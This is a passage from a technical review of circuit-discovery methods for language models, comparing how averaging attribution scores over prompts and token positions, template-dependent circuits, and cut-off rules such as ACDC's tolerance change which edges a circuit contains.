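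The useless edge's signed mean is zero on average at every sample size, and its typical error shrinks as researchers add prompts, so the absolute value of the mean also shrinks towards zero. The mean absolute value and the root mean square do not, because errors cannot cancel once their signs are removed. A second edge with a real effect of 0.5 on every prompt and no estimation error would score 0.5 on all four measures. The useless edge would rank above it on the mean absolute value and the root mean square, however many prompts the researchers used.

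Estimation errors change the ranking only if they are larger for some edges than for others. Equally large errors would inflate every score, but edges with larger real effects would still come first. In practice the errors do differ. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP*, a study of fast approximations to activation patching, that gradient estimates missed important queries and keys especially often. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one word, changing the query or key slightly has almost no effect, but replacing it completely could redirect the head's attention.

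Averaging signed scores doesn't remove errors that have the same sign on most prompts. Syed and colleagues examined several edges for which EAP was far off. In each case, the effect levelled off as they moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value, so the slope at the clean end overestimated the total change. Using more prompts would not correct an error like this, whether the sign is removed before or after averaging.

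### The text and the code of EAP

Syed and colleagues' description of EAP, read literally, averages absolute scores and would select B and D in the example above. Their public code, like the replication in auto_circuit, sums the signed scores before removing the sign and would select D and A. A study can therefore find different edges depending on whether it follows the description or reuses the code.

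The original code also has a setting that turns the absolute value off, and the repository contains IOI results for both options. Without the absolute value, the code keeps an edge only if its signed score reaches the threshold. The thresholds are positive, so the code deletes every edge with a negative score, however large its magnitude.

Later studies handle the sign differently. The usual procedure in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* ranks averaged scores by magnitude, so B would drop out. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) compares two versions of EAP that treat token positions differently, but both sum absolute values over prompts, so B would stay. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) averages the scores of individual MLP neurons over arithmetic problems and keeps the top 1 percent. As written,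 this procedure ranks neurons by signed mean, which would exclude both B and D.

These studies address different questions, and none of the summaries is wrong. But two studies that both use attribution patching may get different results for edges like B even if they use the same model, task and cut-off.

### When a rough list is enough

Kramár and colleagues use two different summaries in the same study, and they do so deliberately. They define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its mean effect over prompts. To estimate it, they average the absolute values of the gradient estimates:

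$$\text{target} = \bigl\lvert \mathbb{E}\,[\,I(x)\,] \bigr\rvert, \qquad \text{estimate} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,\lvert \hat I(x) \rvert\,\bigr].$$

Here $I(x)$ is the exact effect of patching the component on the prompt pair $x$, $\hat I(x)$ is the gradient estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompt pairs. Even with perfect gradient estimates, the target and the estimate would differ for a component like B, where the target is 0 and the estimate is 3.

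The reason is that the team uses the gradient estimates to decide which components to check first, then works down the list with exact patching. A large model has too many components to patch one by one. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. If B ranks too high, a few extra runs of exact patching show that its average effect is zero, but if an important component ranks too low, nobody checks it.

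Suppose a component's true effects on four prompts are 4, −2, 4 and −2, so its mean effect is 1, but the gradient estimates are 3, −3, 3 and −3. Averaging the signed estimates gives zero, so the component drops off the list of candidates. Averaging their absolute values gives 3, which overstates the mean effect but keeps the component on the list for researchers to examine.

Standard EAP has no such check. Researchers rank the edges by estimated score and put the top ones straight into the circuit, so an edge with an inflated score stays in. The argument for taking absolute values first is therefore weaker for EAP than for Kramár and colleagues' procedure, unless the aim is to include edges whose effect changes from prompt to prompt.

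Their results suggest that the mismatch between target and estimate does little harm in a first pass. On 120 pairs of IOI prompts and 100 pairs that test whether a model continues with "a" or "an", attribution patching found the most important components in far fewer runs than checking them in random order. Components like B therefore cannot have ranked high so often that the search needed many more runs. Inflated scores do more harm when the circuit has a fixed size, because each edge included for its inflated score takes the place of another.

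Kramár and colleagues also drop the sign before averaging to deal with cancellation within a single prompt. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, the total is 0.5. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 5 percent too large in magnitude, the estimated total falls to 0.025, a twentieth of the true value.

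Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and then averages the absolute values. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and the average is about 0.93. This is too high, but the component no longer looks irrelevant. GradDrop helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because these near-cancellations tend to occur only on particular prompt pairs. On the other pairs, the component's estimate is large enough to raise its average.

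### How much cancellation is there?

Kramár and colleagues measure how far a component's effects offset each other across prompts with a cancellation ratio:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\bigl\lvert \sum_x I(x) \bigr\rvert}{\sum_x \lvert I(x) \rvert}.$$

The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely. In the example, B has a ratio of 1 and the other edges have a ratio of 0. C's score varies across prompts but is never negative, so the ratio does not reflect the variation that raises C's root mean square.

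Rearranging the formula links two of the summaries exactly:

$$\lvert m \rvert = (1 - r) \times \text{mean absolute value}.$$

Removing the sign after averaging rather than before can change the ranking of edges only if the ratio differs between them. If every edge had a ratio of 0.5, all the scores would halve and the ranking would stay the same, so a high ratio does not by itself change the circuit. But an edge with a mean absolute value of 3 and a ratio of 0.5 has an absolute mean of 1.5, so it falls behind an edge with a mean absolute value of 2 and no cancellation.

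The team plotted the ratio for IOI in models of several sizes, separating components with large total effects from those with small ones, and concluded that cancellation happens frequently. They used exact patching effects, so the changes of sign are not caused by gradient errors. This is more direct evidence of cancellation than the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 change sign between samples. That finding concerns averages over many prompts, and an edge can have a stable positive average while still hurting the model's performance on a third of the prompts.

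How much this matters for circuits is less clear. Kramár and colleagues considered a proper test of the two orders of averaging beyond the scope of their work, so they did not measure how many components would enter or leave the top of the ranking. Such a test would take little extra computation. Researchers could sum the signed scores and their absolute values in the same pass over the data, build a circuit from each, and report the Jaccard index of the two. The public EAP code adds the prompts in a batch together at once, so they would only have to change it to compute a score for each prompt first.

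### Scores from network pruning

The gradient estimate is older than circuit discovery. Kramár and colleagues trace it to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Molchanov and colleagues on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Syed and colleagues list another pruning study, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), among the efficient heuristics for finding circuits.

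Someone who prunes a network usually wants to know which parts they can remove without changing its behavior. Removing B changes the output on every prompt, so for pruning there is a good case for dropping the sign before averaging. Researchers who want to explain a model's average performance on one task have less reason to count B as important. If they want to explain how the model handles each prompt, their situation is closer to the pruner's.

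### Squared scores

Few circuit studies square scores before averaging, and the clearest examples measure connections between features instead of effects on a task metric. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) re-express each layer's activations along new directions, which they treat as features, and estimate how strongly each feature influences those in the next layer. They combine the results over the dataset with the root mean square, which they chose as the simplest alternative to a plain sum, in which positive and negative attributions could cancel.

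Their formula for transformers still permits some cancellation. For each receiving position, it adds up the signed influence from all source positions, then squares the total and averages over receiving positions and texts. If a feature pushes another up from one word and down from an earlier word, its score therefore reflects only the difference.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the resulting scores to remove as many weak connections as possible while keeping accuracy or loss at a set level. In a small image classifier, the method found sparser connections than principal component analysis, a standard alternative. In GPT-2 small and an even smaller language model, the connections remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. The choice of average may have had little to do with this, since the method also depends on how it defines the features. The team left other averages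 to future work.

*SCALAR* (2025) also uses the root mean square to score connections between sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This gives rare but strong connections a better chance of ranking high than the mean absolute value would. If a connection is active on only 1 percent of inputs, always with the same strength, its score is 1/100 of that strength under the mean absolute value and 1/10 under the root mean square.

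The scores in *SCALAR* come from 576 points in the training data, and a second random sample gave nearly identical results. This agreement suggests that the sample is large enough, but it is little evidence that the scores are accurate. The root mean square of pure estimation error also settles at a stable value, as in the table above, so repeated samples can agree on an inflated score.

The mean absolute value (*p* = 1) and the root mean square (*p* = 2) are both power means, which raise each magnitude to the power *p*, average the results, and take the *p*-th root. Values of *p* below 1 favour edges whose effects are steady across prompts. With *p* = 1/2, edge C scores only 0.44, while A, B and D keep their scores of 2, 3 and 2.5.

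The same choice arises when researchers combine scores over different wordings of one prompt. Raising the exponent favours features that matter a great deal for a few wordings over those that matter for most of them. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, released a tool that pools a feature's score over rephrasings of the same fact, but they did not evaluate it.

### Keeping the pattern across prompts

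Each of these summaries reduces an edge to one number before researchers compare it with other edges, which discards information about which edges vary together. Suppose one edge has the scores −3, 3, −3 and 3, with the opposite sign from B's on every prompt, and another has exactly B's scores. Both have a mean absolute value of 3, the same as B. If the edges' effects add up, removing the first edge along with B changes nothing on any prompt, but removing the second along with B shifts the task metric by 6 on every prompt.

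The spectral method by Zhang and colleagues, which scores components without corrupted prompts, retains some of this information. They use 100 examples of each task and write five paraphrases of each example. They compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, then average the signed gradients over the five. They want the differences between paraphrases to cancel in this average because they regard them as noise.

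They arrange the gradients for all the attention heads in a layer in a matrix with one column per example, then apply singular value decomposition instead of averaging over the 100 examples. This finds the main directions in which the gradients lie, including combinations of heads that change together. They keep enough directions to account for 95 percent of the gradients' total squared size. A head's share is the squared size of its part in those directions, divided by its number of weights. They process the MLP weights separately in the same way.

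Reversing the sign of one example's gradient does not change these directions, so the decomposition still captures a pattern that alternates like B's. But the team then multiplies each head's share by a consistency score for its layer. They scale each example's gradient for the layer to length 1, average the 100 results, and take the length of the average. If the gradients all point the same way, the score is 1. If half point one way and half point exactly the opposite way, it is 0, and so is the final score of every head in the layer. Cancellation between examples can therefore still remove a component, but it now depends on the gradients for the whole layer.

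Multiplying all the gradients in a layer by ten would leave both the shares and the consistency unchanged, so a layer with weak but consistent gradients can score as high as one with strong gradients. This would not happen with any of the four summaries of attribution scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared their spectral method with two simpler scores that use the same gradients. One averages the squared size of each component's gradient over the examples, and the other measures only how consistently the gradient points in one direction. They patched attention heads in GPT-2 small in ranked order on six tasks and recorded how quickly performance changed. The squared score did about as well as a random ranking. The consistency score was no better than random over most of the ranking on four tasks, and sometimes worse. The spectral method performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG overall, and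 on four tasks it did better than both among the first ten heads.

Squaring before averaging was not enough to find the important heads from these gradients, but squared attribution scores would not necessarily do as badly. A weight gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, whereas an attribution score estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value on a corrupted prompt. A fairer test would apply all the summaries to the same attribution scores. The spectral decomposition could also use these scores, arranged in a matrix with one row per edge and one column per prompt.

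## Can one average describe prompts and token positions that work differently?

Averaging an edge's scores over a dataset makes sense if the model solves every prompt in roughly the same way. If the model solves half the prompts one way and half another, averaging still produces one score per edge and one circuit. The procedure doesn't test for this, and the circuit can still have high faithfulness. A similar problem arises within a single prompt, because most methods also sum an edge's scores across token positions.

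### One circuit for each prompt

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The book on the table", the model should give singular verbs more probability than plural ones, and after the corrupted prompt "The books on the table", the reverse should hold. The prompts came from 30 templates, sentence patterns with slots for different words. The team scored edges with a new variant of EAP-IG, ranked them by magnitude, and used the same circuit size for every prompt. At that size, faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average.

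In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Random noise in the individual circuits cannot explain this, because it would have lowered the overlap within groups too.

For one pair of prompts from different templates, the team reports circuits of 712 and 754 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means the circuits share 164 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 17. The team also tested each circuit on the other prompt, measuring the probability of the right verbs minus that of the wrong ones.

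| Clean prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the negative value that the first prompt's circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction on the second prompt. But an empty circuit would probably also score below zero, because edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. The figures do show that the first circuit fails on the second prompt, while the second circuit works fairly well on the first.

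The position of the noun might explain the two groups. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb comes last, so the clean and corrupted prompts differ only at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the prompt about senators, attention heads have to carry the information forward from earlier words. Six of the 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version, put the noun that determines the verb last. The model could use one procedure for all 15 patterns and skip a step when that noun is already last.

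The team also reports template-dependent circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are hard to interpret because even with 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the network, they missed the team's faithfulness target. For Greater-Than, the templates share one wording and differ only in the decade of the start year. Circuits for most decades form a continuum instead of separate groups, so the dataset has no obvious dividing point.

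### Do sparse models use one circuit?

Training a model with most of its weights set to zero tends to produce smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues wondered whether this happens because the model merges its circuits for different templates. They tested small code models on closing a string with the matching quotation mark and on continuing correctly after the Python keywords "else" and "elif". The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates, with each circuit containing about 5.2 percent of the model's edges.

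| Model | Quotation marks | else and elif |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights, sparse activations | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because their models have the most similar test loss. The sparse model's circuits overlap less on one task and equally on the other, so sparsity did not merge them. Among the sparse models, overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. But overlap between circuits for different tasks also rises, which suggests that a smaller network may simply reuse more of its parts for unrelated tasks.

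Even at 0.31, circuits of equal size share almost half their edges, so these circuits are far less distinct than the two groups in GPT-2 small.

### The same heads with different inputs

Wu and colleagues cite one other recent study that found template dependence, using a very different method. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from a single run of the model, without patching or corrupted prompts. The method works backwards from the output and identifies the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction in the activations.

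They traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders, with the right answer either first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"). In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. Dividing the dataset by name order would therefore separate the two clusters in GPT-2 small but still mix different circuits in Pythia-160M.

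Their measure of distance is stricter than a comparison of edges, because it also treats two circuits as different if the same edge carries different signals. For example, name mover head 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 clusters but receives very different input in each. Several earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, whereas head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure when the name comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. But if the edges into head 9.9 have similar scores in both clusters, averaging those scores will not reveal the difference.

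To summarise a cluster, Franco and colleagues choose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This is always a circuit they traced on a real prompt, whereas averaging can produce one that matches no prompt.

### How an average mixes two circuits

Suppose a dataset contains two equal-sized groups of prompts. The model uses edges A and B only for group 1, C and D only for group 2, and E and F for both.

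| Edge | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No score is negative, so the scores don't cancel when averaged. If a researcher keeps two edges, the circuit for group 1 is A and B, and the circuit for group 2 is C and D. Averaging the scores selects E and F, which are in neither circuit. If effects are additive and the task metric is zero on corrupted prompts, the circuit from the averaged scores has a faithfulness of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for each group's own circuit.

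Enlarging the averaged circuit to include all six edges makes it fully faithful on both groups, but the model uses only four of those edges on any one prompt. A researcher who explained the six edges as one mechanism would be describing a computation that the model does not perform on any prompt.

The mix of prompts also affects which edges rank highest. If 90 percent of the prompts belong to group 1, the top four edges are A, B, E and F, which make up group 1's circuit. This circuit's faithfulness is only 0.39 on group 2, but that failure doesn't show in the figure for the whole dataset, which is 0.94.

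Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this kind of mixing on real models by combining two unrelated tasks in one dataset. The tasks were addition and entity binding, where the prompt states which object is in which box and the model must name the contents of one box. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5 percent of edges.

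| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its edges, 28 percent are in both single-task circuits, 15 percent are only in the addition circuit, 55 percent are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent are in neither. Across all the task pairs, models and scoring methods tested, 88 to 99 percent of a mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of the single-task circuits.

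At this size, the result resembles the six-edge circuit more than the two-edge one. The mixed circuit contains less than half of the addition circuit's edges but loses no faithfulness on addition, so a circuit with 5 percent of the edges can apparently contain two mechanisms. High faithfulness is therefore poor evidence that a dataset involves only one mechanism.

### Components vary less than edges

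Prompts for the same task can still have much in common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, using five models with two to four billion parameters. They scored attention heads and MLP layers instead of edges and kept the top 10 percent for each prompt. The task's circuit then consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

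With EAP-IG, these shared components made up a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's circuit. The average fell to 38.5 percent when a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit to count as shared. Individual neurons varied much more across prompts, with a median of 3.9 percent under the half-of-prompts rule.

Two prompts can use the same heads and MLP layers but connect them differently, so the high figure for components is consistent with the template studies. Many of the shared components also seem to serve general purposes. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

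*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gives more specific evidence of sharing by comparing prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, 73 percent of a task's "lexical task heads", attention heads that represent the task, were the same for both kinds of prompt. These heads also produced the same outputs for both, but different outputs for different tasks. Some parts of a mechanism can therefore stay the same when the prompt changes a lot, even if others change.

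### Adding up token positions

An edge in GPT-2 small exists at every token position but may matter at only one or two. Suppose an edge contributes 5 at the second "John" in an IOI prompt and −4 at the last word. Its total across positions is 1, so it ranks low despite two strong effects. An edge that contributes 0.4 at each of 14 positions totals 5.6 and ranks above one that contributes 5 at a single position and nothing elsewhere.

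Whether these totals are wrong depends on the kind of circuit. If a researcher has to keep or remove an edge at all positions together, the signed sum is the right estimate of the effect of removing it. But it hides differences between positions, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledged in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. An earlier manual analysis had found that one attention head did two different jobs at different positions, and their automated method could not tell those jobs apart.

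In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues used EAP scores for IOI in GPT-2 small to rank edges in two ways, by summing signed scores over positions and by summing their absolute values. The two rankings differed in 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges, compared with only 3.9 percent when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data. Ranking by the sum of absolute values and ranking by only the largest absolute value differed by 17.5 percent.

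Their solution is to give each component a separate place in the graph at every token position. This requires new edges for attention, which carries information between positions. To score such an edge, they replace one query, key or value with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output, and estimate the effect on the task metric *M*:

$$(z^*_{h,t} - z_{h,t})^\top \, \nabla_{z_{h,t}} M.$$

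Here $z_{h,t}$ is the output of head *h* at position *t* on the clean prompt, and $z^*_{h,t}$ is its output after the replacement. The method recomputes the attention pattern exactly and approximates only what happens after the head. This should help with queries and keys, whose effects ordinary gradients often miss.

The position-aware graph is much larger, with about 593,000 edges for an average IOI prompt in GPT-2 small instead of 32,491. Even so, position-aware circuits matched the model's top prediction as often as ordinary circuits did, with far fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from the definition of an ordinary circuit, which includes an edge either at every position or at none.

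When prompts differ in length, the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "first name" or "action", and average the scores for each span. A language model can write the labels, but the choice of spans affects the result. On Greater-Than, one automatically written scheme put all four digits of the start year into a single span. The small circuits found with it were less faithful than those from a scheme that separated the century from the last two digits. The method still adds signed scores within each span, so some cancellation remains.

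The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, so the team had to split the IOI prompts by name order. Franco and colleagues found the same division in GPT-2 small.

### How much do positions cancel?

A check from June 2026 suggests that cancellation between positions is sometimes small. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied whether circuits differ between common and rare words, and concluded that the differences they found did not reflect different computations. They calculated EAP-IG scores for each edge at each position in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C".

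Adding signed scores over positions cancelled only 7 to 13 percent of their total magnitude. But this task leaves less room for cancellation than IOI does, because the clean and corrupted prompts differed at only five positions, and the last of these, where the model makes its prediction, accounted for 64 to 74 percent of the total magnitude.

The two studies also measure different things. If 10 of 100 equally strong edges cancel completely and the rest not at all, only 10 percent of the total magnitude disappears, but those 10 edges drop to the bottom of the ranking. A small total loss can therefore change a circuit noticeably. However, the 17.1 percent that Haklay and colleagues found may overstate true cancellation, because sums of absolute values also accumulate estimation errors at every position. Applying both measures to the same scores would show how far the studies really disagree.

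Makou and colleagues did not search for new circuits with separate edges at each position, so their check does not show how much the circuits would change.

### One circuit or several?

Franco and colleagues respond to template dependence by studying a representative circuit for each cluster of prompts. Wu and colleagues see this dependence as a weakness of current models. They argue that people can phrase a task in endless ways, so researchers may never find a complete circuit for it or reliably predict how changing a known circuit will affect a new template.

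This conclusion goes further than the results. In GPT-2 small, 30 agreement templates produced only two groups of circuits, and 15 wordings of IOI made no clear difference. A few circuits might cover most templates, but researchers would still have to test each new template.

Separate circuits describe each group of prompts more accurately, but they leave less data for each average. If a researcher divides 1,000 prompts equally among 30 templates, each circuit is based on about 33 prompts, and the standard error of an edge's mean score is typically about 5.5 times as large as it would be with all 1,000. Some apparent differences between templates will be noise. Researchers also need a way to determine which circuit applies to a new prompt.

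A single circuit for the whole task uses all the data and can predict average performance on similar prompts. But it doesn't show which edges the model uses on a particular prompt, and it may miss a mechanism that matters for only a few prompts. It also depends on how many prompts of each template the dataset contains.

Researchers can choose between the two by testing whether a circuit found on one group of prompts still works on another. Rai and colleagues ran this test on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models.

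| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling the variants looks reasonable for sequence completion but risky for IOI. Many pairs worked in only one direction, which suggests that some circuits contain most of what another variant needs plus something extra, as with the two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge overlap would have been a poor substitute for this test because the median Jaccard index was almost the same for pairs that worked in both directions (0.54) and pairs that worked in only one (0.55).

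Because the test requires researchers to know which groups to compare, Rai and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering prompts according to which edges had high scores. The clustering separated different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, there were seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The clustering mostly separated the variants in all seven, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. They also had to supply the number of groups within each task, because the automatic method split the prompts into too many groups.

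## How does the cut-off decide how large the circuit is and what belongs to it?

After scoring every edge, researchers need a rule for choosing which edges to keep. They can keep a fixed number of top-ranked edges, or every edge above a minimum score. They can also delete edges one at a time for as long as the model's output hardly changes, or keep just enough top-ranked edges to make up a set share of the total score.

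These rules can give very different circuits from the same scores. For example, eight components might have scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −2, −3 and −5, where a positive score again means that the component helps. If the effects are additive and the task metric is zero on corrupted prompts, the full model's metric is 5, and a circuit's faithfulness is the sum of its components' scores divided by 5.

| Rule | Components kept | Faithfulness |
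|---|---|---|
| Top three by signed score | 5, 4, 3 | 2.4 |
| Top three by magnitude | 5, −5, 4 | 0.8 |
| Signed score of at least 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 2.4 |
| Magnitude of at least 3 | 5, −5, 4, 3, −3 | 0.8 |
| 90 percent of the net total (5) | 5 | 1.0 |
| 90 percent of the positive total (15) | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| 90 percent of the absolute total (25) | 5, −5, 4, 3, −3, 2, −2 | 0.8 |

The table has no row for deleting components one at a time because, when effects are additive, this gives the same circuits as a minimum score. The last three rows all use a cut-off of 90 percent, but they keep one, four and seven components, and none of these circuits has a faithfulness of 0.9.

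### A fixed number or a minimum score

Taking a fixed number of edges makes all circuits the same size, which is convenient for comparing tasks or methods. But some mechanisms involve far more edges than others. If only 20 edges have scores well above zero, a circuit of 500 edges contains 480 that hardly matter, and small errors in the scores determine which 480 are included. If 2,000 edges have similar scores, a circuit of 500 leaves out 1,500 that matter about as much as the ones it contains.

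A minimum score lets the circuit's size vary with the task, but the share of the model's performance it represents depends on the task's metric. GPT-2 small's performance is 3.80 on IOI, measured in logits, and 0.81 on Greater-Than, measured in probability. A minimum score of 0.01 is therefore about 0.3 percent of the model's performance on IOI but 1.2 percent on Greater-Than.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a relative cut-off instead. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of that sum, which left 257 neurons. Since each score is at least 0.5 percent, together they must come to more than 128 percent of the sum. The total can exceed 100 percent because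 a contribution that passes through neurons in several layers is counted once in each layer.

This rule uses signed scores, so a neuron that lowers the five logits cannot enter the circuit, however strong its effect. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Arora and colleagues ranked edges by magnitude to select them, which admits strong negative edges. Readers therefore have to check how each experiment treats inhibition.

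### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC doesn't rank edges at all. It tests each edge in a network from which it has already removed others:

1. Start with the full network and go through its components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace its clean activation with the corrupted one. Edges deleted earlier stay corrupted.
3. Measure how much the loss rises compared with its value before this replacement.
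4. Delete the edge for good if the loss rises by less than a set tolerance. Otherwise restore it.

This procedure works better than ranking edges by their individual scores when two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Corrupting either edge alone changes nothing, so both score zero under exact patching and the ranking leaves both out. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first. The other edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it and the circuit still works.

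The drawback is that the choice between A and B depends only on the order of testing. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the search tested edges from later layers before those from earlier layers, and edges from higher-numbered heads before those from lower-numbered heads. Changing the order changed the results in one of the paper's experiments.

The tolerance also limits how much each deletion can raise the loss, but not the total increase. If 20 deletions each raise the loss by 0.04 and the tolerance is 0.05, ACDC makes all of them, and the loss rises by 0.8. Makou and colleagues used ACDC with KL divergence to study sequence copying in Pythia models, and their figures show how far small losses can add up.

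| Model | Edges in the model | Tolerance | Edges kept | KL divergence of the circuit | Divergence divided by tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 0.24 | about 150 |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 0.28 | about 440 |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 0.29 | about 1,160 |
| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 0.48 | about 300 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 0.50 | about 790 |

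These figures don't fit the formula in the same paper. Read literally, the formula allows a deletion only if the circuit's total divergence from the full model stays below the tolerance, so divergences of 0.24 to 0.50 would be impossible. The software almost certainly compares the tolerance with the increase in divergence at each step, as ACDC normally does.

### When deleting an edge improves performance

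With a signed loss, ACDC deletes harmful edges no matter how large their effect. Suppose the loss is the logit difference multiplied by −1 and the tolerance is 0.1. If corrupting a helpful edge raises the loss by 0.5, ACDC keeps the edge because the change exceeds the tolerance. If corrupting a harmful edge lowers the loss by 0.5, ACDC deletes it because −0.5 is less than 0.1. This is why negative heads drop out of ACDC circuits based on the logit difference, as they did in the IOI experiments described earlier.

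If a researcher forgets to multiply the metric by −1, corrupting a helpful edge gives a negative change, so ACDC deletes every helpful edge and keeps only the strongly harmful ones. Comparing the magnitude of the change with the tolerance would keep both strongly helpful and strongly harmful edges.

Written descriptions of ACDC don't always specify whether the sign of a change counts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, describes ACDC as removing an edge if the change in the model's output is smaller than a threshold, and gives the logit difference as one possible metric. A programmer could reasonably compare either the signed change or its absolute value with the threshold, and the two programs would find different circuits.

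Using KL divergence only partly prevents ACDC from deleting harmful edges. Deleting a strong harmful edge from the intact model changes the output, so the divergence rises and ACDC keeps the edge. But after ACDC has deleted many slightly helpful edges, the circuit favours the right answer less than the model does. Deleting a harmful edge at that point can bring the output closer to the original and lower the divergence, in which case ACDC deletes the edge.

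### Edges that lead nowhere

An edge can affect the output only if it lies on a path from the input to the output. Taking the *n* highest-scoring edges does not guarantee such a path. Suppose information travels from the input to the output through two components, R and P. The path through R has two edges, each with a score of 4. The edge from the input to P has a score of 6, but after P the information spreads over six separate paths whose edges all have a score of 1.

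The top two edges are the one into P and one of the two edges on the path through R. They don't form a complete path, so nothing remains once the researcher removes dead ends. The top three edges include the whole path through R, but the edge into P is still a dead end, so the final circuit excludes it even though it is the strongest edge in the network.

The greedy search that Hanna and colleagues used in 2024 avoids this problem because it starts at the logits and adds only edges that lead into the circuit built so far. In the example, its first two steps add the two edges of the path through R, so the circuit works at *n* = 2.

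The search can still add components that receive nothing from the input, so Hanna and colleagues prune the circuit afterwards. Removing one component can leave another with no outgoing edges, so they repeat the pruning until no dead ends remain. Searching forwards from the input could instead add components that don't lead to the output. Hanna and colleagues believe that finding the best connected circuit exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for large networks. The later attempt with integer programming, described above, gained little.

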